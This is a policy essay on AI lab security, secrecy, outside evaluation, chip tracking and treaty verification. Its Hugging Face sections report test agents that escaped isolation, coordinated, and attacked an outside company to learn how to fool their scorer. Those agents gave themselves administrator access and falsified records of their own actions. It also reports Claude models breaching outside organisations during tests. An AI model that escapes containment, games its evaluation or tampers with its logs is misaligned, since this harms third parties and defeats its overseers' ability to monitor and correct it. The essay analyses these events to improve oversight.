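Companies do not publish their security levels, according to the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, which would fall short even of SL2. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its new security standard was meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly the aim of SL3 rather than SL4 or SL5.

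The best evidence from 2026 is the report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems during their attack on Hugging Face. In a separate test, another internal model created new administrator access for itself. An agent running inside a company's network is in much the same position as a dishonest employee, whom SL3 should stop, so parts of OpenAI's research network were probably below SL3 in mid-2026. Neither incident shows that the weights were within reach.

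Theft of an AI system would do harm under either threat. If China is the main threat, a theft wipes out the lead that export controls and data centres were meant to protect. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with no lead cannot take safety precautions without risking losing the race. If misaligned AI is the main threat, each theft gives the system to another group that may run it without safeguards, and that officials would have to find before they could shut down every copy. Many of the barriers that keep thieves out also make it harder for a system to copy itself to another network.

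### Guarding know-how

Laboratories also want to protect their methods, which are harder to secure than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's five security levels to the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Weights can stay on a few servers, but techniques are in code, documents and researchers' heads, and a short conversation can sometimes reveal one. The experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers could easily exploit careless talk and other human failings.

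Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already take the measures in the two lowest levels. The upper levels would change how researchers live. Level 4 includes reviews of publications and social media, limits on foreign travel, and a requirement to report relationships. Level 5 adds a ban on remote work and may include on-site housing. Both levels divide staff into compartments so that no single spy can learn everything.

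These measures would make it harder to report problems with a model. A researcher who needs permission to publish may not be able to warn outsiders about a model's behaviour, and compartments can spread the signs of a problem across teams that are not allowed to share what they find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which techniques deserve this much protection by weighing a technique's value against the disruption. A fair weighing would include the warnings that secrecy might prevent.

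### Hiding capabilities and misbehaviour

Outside researchers are often better placed than a company's own staff to look for embarrassing problems in its AI systems, but they can't study behaviour the company keeps secret. This secrecy also leaves legislators and the public to judge the company's safety from the products it sells.

Staff who see a problem may be afraid to mention it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with such evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and worried that the company would search their personal phones.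 Even a justified dismissal can therefore silence people, unless the company makes clear what they may safely say.

Foreign governments may assume the worst about a secret project. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be too big to hide, but that satellite images wouldn't show its safety tests. China would know that the United States was building something powerful but not how carefully, and might hurry its own work or consider an attack.

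The case for hiding capabilities is stronger than the case for hiding misbehaviour. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take fewer risks when nobody knows who is strong, so a company that announces a breakthrough might lead its rivals to take more risks. But companies already publish test scores to attract customers, and a government that hid only its most alarming results would not hide the project itself. The model gives no reason to think that hiding accidents makes anyone safer.

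### A closed national project

A single government project could combine all these kinds of secrecy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, as quoted by Katzke and Futerman, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The quoted words are about speed rather than secrecy, but the original Manhattan Project was among the most secret undertakings in American history, and a programme meant to beat China would have strong reasons to be secretive too.

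*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares such a project with three alternatives. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default. Their ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule |
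|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, lightly regulated | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States deter one another by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| An international ability to halt AI development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Moving from private companies to a national project lowers the risk of misuse, because fewer people can get hold of the system. On Barnett and Scher's ratings, it does not lower the risk of losing control, and it raises the risks of war and permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks alignment is easier than Barnett and Scher do might rate the risk of losing control lower in both cases, but a national project would still frighten rivals and concentrate power.

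Supporters can reply that one project would end the race between American companies and let officials apply the same safeguards everywhere. Barnett and Scher also count central safeguards as an advantage, but they ask how the project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. In a closed project, the people best able to judge this would have careers that depended on finishing it. Members of Congress with clearances might oversee the project, but they would depend heavily on what the staff told them. During the Cold War, even people with high clearances struggled to get nuclear safety findings to officials who would act on them.

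Secrecy would not guarantee security. Katzke and Futerman point out that Soviet spies obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project. They add that extreme security might drive away talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in a few places would make it an easier target for a military strike.

Katzke and Futerman also fear that the people in charge of the system could use it to overturn democracy. They argue that it would need principles its operators could not override, similar to the ones citizens expect soldiers to follow when they refuse illegal orders. If a small group chose those principles quickly and in secret, nobody else could check that they existed.

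### Hugging Face as a test

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that disclosure can be useful. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had meant to isolate the agents, but they found ways to communicate and reached the internet.

OpenAI did not notice at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack was at its height from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. One of its monitoring tools had raised an alert on 19 July, so the company might have worked it out without the announcement. But the public first heard of the attack from the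 victim. If the agents had broken into another part of a closed government project, the public might never have heard of it.

OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so a test of finished products would have missed it. According to Forlini, the report also found that the agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time to work on a task that might be impossible, and that some early signals could have prompted OpenAI to respond sooner.

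OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their work changed the public account of the incident in at least three ways.

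- **Scale.** About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).
- **Motive.** Press accounts described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.
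- **Evidence.** Agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Developers who rely on such records to catch a misaligned system now know that they need checks on the records too.

The investigation was still narrow. It did not cover OpenAI's decisions, its planned repairs or the intrusion into its own systems, and the company could redact anything that was not public. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of computing credits for its experiments. The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. They also admitted that some of their editorial choices reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, a pressure that even careful investigators face when access depends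 on a company's goodwill.

Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models reached the internet from test environments Anthropic had meant to seal, and entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed three such breaches at the end of July, in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). METR is investigating these as well. Two leading companies failed in similar ways within a few months, which suggests a weakness in how the industry tests its models. Nobody could have seen this pattern if each company had kept its incidents secret.

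### Secret weights and open findings

The METR investigation also shows that outsiders can learn a lot about a system without moving its weights. Evaluators can work on the company's premises, question the model and read its transcripts through the same copy-resistant software that RAND recommends for staff. A government could give them security clearances, as it does for contractors who inspect weapons. They would then report in full to officials and publish what they were allowed to.

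Secrecy still conflicts to some extent with outside evaluation. Some of RAND's experts wanted only a few dozen people to have authorised access to the weights, but evaluators who study a model's internals need closer access than those who only talk to it. Evaluators also need to see across the compartments that keep out spies. This makes them attractive targets for foreign intelligence services, so they would need vetting as strict as that of senior staff. A small group of well-vetted evaluators is a better compromise than many visitors or none.

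In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed evaluators who would have roughly an employee's access throughout development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is too late, because a misaligned system might sabotage its successor long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and habits, which no test of the model would reveal. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident supports the argument.

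The arrangements that followed are rather different from the pledges. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

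OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, praises the choice of partners but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the weaker White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

How much these arrangements achieve will depend on what evaluators are allowed to do with unfavorable findings. Apollo proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove and then report on publicly. This is harder for a company to evade than a general review, because readers would notice if a report left out one of the claims. Evaluators should also be able to list what they asked to see and were refused.

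Investigations after an accident need different terms. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker, narrower inquiry to establish the basic facts. At OpenAI, METR could do little more than this narrower inquiry.

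Evaluators can miss things that staff notice, so staff still need whistleblower protection. California's law protects some whistleblowers, but a rule that covers reports to public officials may not cover conversations with private evaluators, which Balesni and Korbak say they lost their jobs over. Companies could publish a list of subjects that staff may always raise with embedded evaluators, and legislators could forbid punishment for doing so. The protection need not cover weights or training methods. Katzke and Futerman suggest that whistleblowers could help expose a state that was breaking an agreement on superintelligence, so the same rules might later help make a treaty credible.

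### When safety findings leak capability

The best objection to openness is that a description of how a system misbehaved can also teach people how to build or misuse one. By Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' figures, a leaked technique that halved the compute needed for a given performance would equal about eight months of ordinary progress. That is more than the gap that Britain's AI Security Institute measured between American and Chinese models on cyber tasks. An account of the training that caused an accident might well contain such a technique, and a detailed account of an attack might help criminals.

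If a laboratory reports that its system can do a new kind of research, even without explaining how, rivals learn that the goal is within reach and may spend more on pursuing it. For someone who fears China most, this is a reason to share some capability results only with cleared officials.

Most findings about misbehaviour would hardly help a Chinese laboratory build a stronger model. Knowing that agents behave worse on impossible tasks, for example, would mainly help it avoid an accident. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning and removed some figures to protect its methods. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In this case, at least, OpenAI could protect its techniques and still let the public learn roughly what had happened.

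The table suggests who should see each kind of information, as an inference from this evidence.

| Information | Who should see it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A small, vetted staff, and evaluators through software that makes copying hard | Whoever copies them has the system |
| Training methods | Staff and cleared evaluators who need them | A short description may be enough to copy them |
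| How a system got past its safeguards | Evaluators and other developers' security teams | Others can fix the same weakness, but attackers could use it |
| How often and in what conditions systems misbehave | The public | It helps everyone avoid accidents and few people build stronger systems |

Many findings will fall between two rows, and the company currently decides which one applies. It may in good faith mistake a risk to its reputation for a risk to its security, since a public account of an accident can harm both. An official with a security clearance and the power to overrule redactions would be more neutral, unless the government was running the project itself.

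## Tracking chips and verifying limits on training

Officials who want to stop chip smuggling and researchers who want to slow AI development need much of the same information, including where advanced chips are and what they are doing. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, calls monitoring computing power one of the most promising ways to check on developers, partly because frontier AI can't be built without computing power. But a chip's location gives little information about what it is computing, and Beijing may not accept evidence that Washington finds sufficient.

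### How a location check works

The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. A check then takes four steps:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server confirms the signature, which no other chip should be able to produce, and measures the delay.
4. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

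Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back:

maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds / 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China. Hanoi is much closer to the border, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server in less than a millisecond to show that it isn't in China.

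Relaying the signal through another country only adds delay, so it can't make a distant chip look close. But a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since a congested network also causes delay. Officials would have to treat a slow reply as a reason to send an inspector.

A smuggler has two better options. One is to disconnect the chip from the internet, which a private training cluster hardly needs. Officials would then know the chip was missing but not where it was, and it would keep working unless it was designed to require regular permission from outside. The other is to extract the chip's key, so that a cheap computer in Singapore can answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. This may cost too much for a trader reselling a few chips, but a government could spend millions on breaking one design and then use the method on thousands of chips. A check that deters smugglers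 might therefore not be enough for a treaty.

### Tracking bills and Nvidia's software

No American law required location checks in early December 2026, but the Chip Security Act, one of the three bills headed for the annual defence package, would require tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. By early November, the Trump administration had discussed the bills with legislators but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

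The Act may not lead to location checks of the kind described above. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits of the buyer's site, and gives the department up to a year to impose one. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason.

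In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

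Nvidia has since done part of this on its own. At the end of November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for American government audits. This helps against diversion, but a dishonest customer can defeat software it controls more easily than a mechanism built into the chip.

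Both the Act and Nvidia's rule deal with chips abroad, which is sensible if the main threat is China. If the main threat is misaligned AI, the largest gap is in the United States, where American companies train the strongest models. Nick Marsh, who has worked with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI scenarios, wants a registry of chips everywhere. His paper *Early US policy priorities for AGI* suggests that the government could use its existing powers to gather information from companies in the United States, and its intelligence agencies to look for large data centres elsewhere. The registry would help against smuggling now, and could later become the American contribution to an agreement if Washington shared it.

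### Reports and inspections

A developer can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, in about 23 days.

Officials can compare the computing a developer reports using for training with its chips and electricity use. A company that reports a small run but has kept a huge cluster busy for months would need to explain the difference. In a rivalry, Washington could use such reports to see how far ahead its companies are, but they wouldn't reduce smuggling. They would be more useful if misaligned AI were the main danger, because officials would learn of a dangerous run before it finished, provided developers had to report in advance. Beijing, however, has little reason to believe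 an American company's unchecked report.

Inspectors can supply the missing evidence by counting chips, looking for ones that have disappeared, and comparing power use with a site's records. A technique called attestation helps them tell real chips from dummies. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that outsiders can already use attestation to verify that a processor is, for example, a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. A related technique can show what code is running in a protected part of a chip.

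Inspections would catch smugglers and could also show that a country was keeping to a slowdown. But visits between rivals could expose technical secrets in a way that visits to a Malaysian importer would not. An inspector from China might learn how an American laboratory designs its clusters, so both sides would want methods that reveal as little as possible.

### What a cluster is computing

The hardest task is telling training apart from inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. A deal that allowed only inference would let companies keep earning money from their data centres. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips used for inference need to exchange far less data.

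Inspectors could therefore remove the fast connections between groups of chips, or limit how much data passes between them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a 2026 forum post, judges that governments could securely do either with a year of preparation, and could cut bandwidth to as little as 100 kilobits a second. At that speed, sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about two and a half years. The limit would still allow two or three 750-word answers each second, but very little video.

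Developers would look for ways to train with less communication. Even if they could compress an update a hundredfold, it would take about nine days to send, which would severely slow most training. But nobody knows how far such methods can improve.

Network taps offer a more detailed check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable that enters or leaves a cluster. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The auditor receives only the fingerprints at first, and can later challenge the operator to put randomly chosen pieces of the original data into a secure test environment. Other computers then repeat the work to confirm, for example, that an approved model produced the given answers from the given questions.

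Random checks make large-scale cheating risky. If the operator falsified 1 per cent of its records, an auditor who tested 300 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. This works only if the taps cover every cable and the chips have no other way to send or store information.

Such a system is still some way from use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Ulyssean and Amodo Design have built prototype taps. According to the notes for *Fides*, an open-source test version, Amodo graded 17 strands of engineering work the approach needs and found six not started and seven not on track. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unsolved problems with splitting optical signals and manufacturing enough taps, and calls for pilot projects.

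These checks suit large clusters but not weapons in the field. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. An agreement could therefore limit the training of a model while leaving each army unable to check what AI the other had put in its drones.

### Plan A and the halt

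Two plans show how these measures might fit together. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", was released in July (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, describes the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the agreement, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Both countries then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems under guard to work on alignment.

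The other plan is to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can continue without catastrophic risk, which might take decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

| | Plan A | The halt |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | In audited data centres, below a rising ceiling | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; monitored above 10²² |
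| Research on better methods | Slowed, and developers must publish it | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence or endangers verification |
| Chips outside audited sites | As close to none as possible | At most 16 H100s or the equivalent in one place |
| A cost its supporters admit | No new open-weight models | The United States gives up its lead |

The halt is much stricter. DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025, used about four times as much training compute as the halt would allow. The 16-chip limit fits the thresholds fairly well because, at the speeds assumed above, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the ban threshold.

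Both plans would buy time if misaligned AI is the main danger, but they would give up a chance to win if China is, and the harm would then depend on how quickly Washington noticed cheating. Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and report that his team gives Plan A or something like it only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

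Building the ability to verify a deal is a much smaller commitment than signing one. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that verification would need less than $10 billion of initial hardware and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Marsh proposes starting with transparency and checks at each side's large data centres, without limiting what either may build. Preparing to verify seems a low-regret measure, but only if companies can install the equipment without giving spies a new way in.

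### When China makes its own chips

Verification is easiest while a few companies design advanced chips and a few factories make them. Inspectors can compare the factories' records with the chips they find. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring could become impossible if the supply chain grows less concentrated. Marsh adds that each year of delay leaves more chips to find and gives China more time to build its own industry.

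Export controls may weaken a future agreement if they push China to make its own chips, since American location checks don't cover Chinese chips. To take invented numbers, if inspectors miss 1 per cent of foreign-made chips in China and 20 per cent of Chinese ones, they would miss 20 times as many chips if China's stock were all Chinese-made as they would if the same number were all foreign-made.

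| Share of China's computing power from Chinese chips | Share that inspectors miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 12.4% |

The earlier formula assumes that better methods halve the compute a model needs every eight months. A project with 2.9 per cent of the compute would then be about 41 months behind one with all of it, and a project with 12.4 per cent would be 24 months behind.

An agreement would still be possible if China could make its own advanced chips. Plan A assumes that American inspectors would enter Chinese factories and Chinese inspectors would enter American and allied ones. The difficulty would be chips made before the inspectors arrived, which a factory could hide. Controls on chip-making tools give China a reason to make its own tools, but they also slow the growth of the stock that inspectors would have to find. Marsh says opinions on export controls differ within the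 AI Futures Project. Anyone who expects to want an agreement should prefer to negotiate before Chinese factories produce large numbers of advanced chips.

### Hidden chips and better methods

Plan A assumes that China hides the 1.5 per cent of its chips that inspectors fail to find and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. Alexander reports an estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. But the formula puts a project with 1.5 per cent of the compute only about four years behind, and the delay would reach ten years only if methods improved at less than half their recent rate.

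Plan A gives reasons to expect slower progress in the hidden project. A small project can run few experiments, and the agreement is meant to slow research on methods everywhere. But Plan A also requires companies to publish the research behind their models, so that no firm or country gains a monopoly, and the hidden project could read that research too.

Better training methods also weaken any fixed limit on training compute. If they keep halving the compute required every eight months, a run of 10²⁴ operations will match today's run of 10²⁶ after about four and a half years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips, and concede that advances in AI could make their proposed agreement less effective.

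In a forum debate on *AI 2040*, one critic wants to go further and stop researchers from sharing advances, since someone might find a method that needs only modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that this would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. His team is open to stricter measures if they win political support. Another participant prefers to restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve slowly, which would also leave less hardware for anyone who broke the agreement.

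### Distrust and surveillance

In July 2025, after American legislators had called for chip tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. A location check that Washington controls would strengthen Beijing's suspicion of American chips and give Chinese buyers another reason to choose domestic ones.

Network taps partly address this. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the two sides can share simple components that either can inspect, and have separate computers check one another's results, so that neither has to trust a processor made by the other. Both sides seem less likely to accept another part of Plan A, in which software would eventually let China or the United States stop the chips in any data centre at any time. That would help against a misaligned system, but it would also let China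 shut down American data centres in a crisis over Taiwan.

Some critics fear that chip rules would lead to general surveillance. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) answers that Plan A would regulate AI chips much as the United States regulates addictive medicines, with registered factories and buyers, and inspections. People would not need a licence for a phone or laptop. Alexander cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to recruit in secret.

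The comparison with medicines is fair for factories and warehouses but less so inside a data centre. A tap on a cluster that serves a chatbot records what people ask it. The auditor might see only fingerprints, but the operator has to keep the original text long enough to answer a challenge. Plan A also calls for companies to keep no data from consumer AI, which conflicts with this unless challenges come quickly and operators then delete the text. Bandwidth limits avoid most of this problem, because an inspector needs to know only how much data passed through a cable.

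## Testing, crisis channels and resilience

A government can test AI models, collect accident reports and plan for an emergency by itself, whereas verification requires an agreement to verify. These measures don't depend on being ahead of China, so they add little race pressure. They can still fail, and some could cause harm if they did.

### Government testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science ministry. Both began as AI safety institutes and took their current names in 2025. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, so they test models only when companies agree. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the British institute and the standards agency that houses CAISI both evaluate whether models can do AI research on their own, the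 ability most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, about what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend on capital projects every hour in 2026. In a companion post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they propose a staff of 184 but argue that CAISI's powers matter more than its size. They would give it a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, post its staff inside AI companies, and let it pay for some of the companies' safety work. But if CAISI funds a company's safety team and needs the company's permission to see its models, it may hesitate to publish bad results about that company.

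Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought definitions of advanced AI based on benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They would rather know whether a system can automate much of AI research, work alone for long periods or change the outcome of a war.

Passing a test can make people less careful. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerously misaligned, and that a company's ordinary precautions, such as monitoring, would stop half of the dangerous models from doing harm. Without testing, 5 per cent of models do harm. If a test catches 30 per cent of the dangerous models and the company keeps its precautions, this falls to 3.5 per cent. If the company treats a pass as proof of safety and drops its precautions, it rises to 7 per cent. On these assumptions, testing that leads a company to drop its precautions does more harm than good whenever the test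 catches a smaller share of dangerous models than the precautions would have stopped.

Testing can also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and the Institute for Progress notes that the UK AI Security Institute has since reported a similar, less serious incident. Government testers therefore need facilities at least as secure as those they criticise.

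### Incident reports and emergency plans

According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose a case like the Hugging Face attack. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would cover models used only inside a company, including any that has shown, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up AI research. Incident reports would help if China were the main threat, because Chinese hackers will turn out to be behind some incidents. They would help more if misaligned AI were the main threat, because small failures may be the only warning.

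Counting incident reports can mislead officials, though, because a company that watches its systems closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, and so would seem more dangerous. If officials punished every report, companies would have a reason to look less. A safer policy would punish concealment and be lenient toward prompt reports of near misses.

Reports help in an emergency only if someone can act on them, so an emergency plan would need one office that could compare what victims and AI developers know. When Hugging Face announced its breach, it didn't know who was responsible, and the evidence was in OpenAI's records. Fist and colleagues propose something close to such an office: cloud, internet, financial and security companies would pool data to track AI-driven attacks across thousands of targets. The system doesn't exist yet. It would be as useful against Chinese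 hackers as against rogue agents, but anyone who broke into it would learn a lot about American defences.

The office would also need authority to order a shutdown, and a way to reach the companies when ordinary networks can't be trusted. Robot Insurgency's participants lacked both, and the Federation lists emergency planning as an option. A misaligned system might read a plan stored on a network it had entered, so the crucial parts should be kept offline. A government could abuse emergency powers by using the threat of rogue AI as an excuse to switch off a critic's computers. A time limit and quick court review would reduce that danger without delaying the first response.

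### The channel to Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

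On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command", The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The summit in Shenzhen the following week was supposed to advance the dialogue. Trump announced "joint guardrails" afterwards but did not describe them. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

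A crisis channel with Beijing is valuable because AI agents that escape from an American company might attack Chinese computers, and China might take this for an act of war. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help both countries contain the agents. But the company must first notice the escape and tell Washington, and Washington must then be willing to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure that may reveal what American systems can do. If companies have no duty to report incidents to the government, Washington may have no warning to send, so a domestic reporting requirement is almost a precondition for an effective channel.

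A crisis channel also depends on China answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call with the US defence secretary. The US-Soviet hotline of 1963 did not guarantee good communication either. Routine use would help, because officials who have exchanged reports of small accidents will find it easier to believe a message about a large one.

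Sharing an automatic test of hacking skill might improve a rival's cyberweapons, because a developer can train a model by rewarding it for passing the test. Tests of whether a model obeys a shutdown order or tampers with its records would be safer to share, although a developer could also train a model to pass them without making it trustworthy.

### Five criteria for a low-regret measure

Over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI research. Fist and colleagues were not sure that pacing would be worth its costs, so they looked for preparations that would be worth making anyway. They say any intervention should meet five criteria:

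1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

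Their 23 recommendations cover transparency, state capacity, risk management, verification, resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. The criteria are better at screening out measures that would be regretted if the danger never came than measures that would make the danger worse. The third criterion covers the case where the risks are unlikely, but none directly addresses whether a measure would bring a dangerous system closer. Three of the recommendations show how much this omission matters.

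**A secure government data centre.** Fist and colleagues want agencies to build a prototype that meets one of RAND's two highest security levels. They cite a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. In a rivalry with China, the data centre would keep the most sensitive model weights from Chinese spies. If misaligned AI were the main threat, testers could study a dangerous model there with less risk that it escapes. The measure would help in both cases at a modest price, but it could fail if the government used the building mainly to run powerful models out of public view.

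**Thresholds for automated research.** CAISI would write guidelines on when the risk from automated AI research becomes unacceptable, and on how companies should then move researchers and computing power to safety work or ordinary products. Writing the guidelines has almost no downside, whichever threat is greater. Following them could reduce the United States' lead, and Fist and colleagues accept that rules for American companies alone might favour Chinese ones. If misalignment is the main danger, the choice of threshold is crucial. One threshold they offer as an illustration is a misalignment incident that causes a certain amount of harm, but a system that hid its aims until it was strong would cross it too late.

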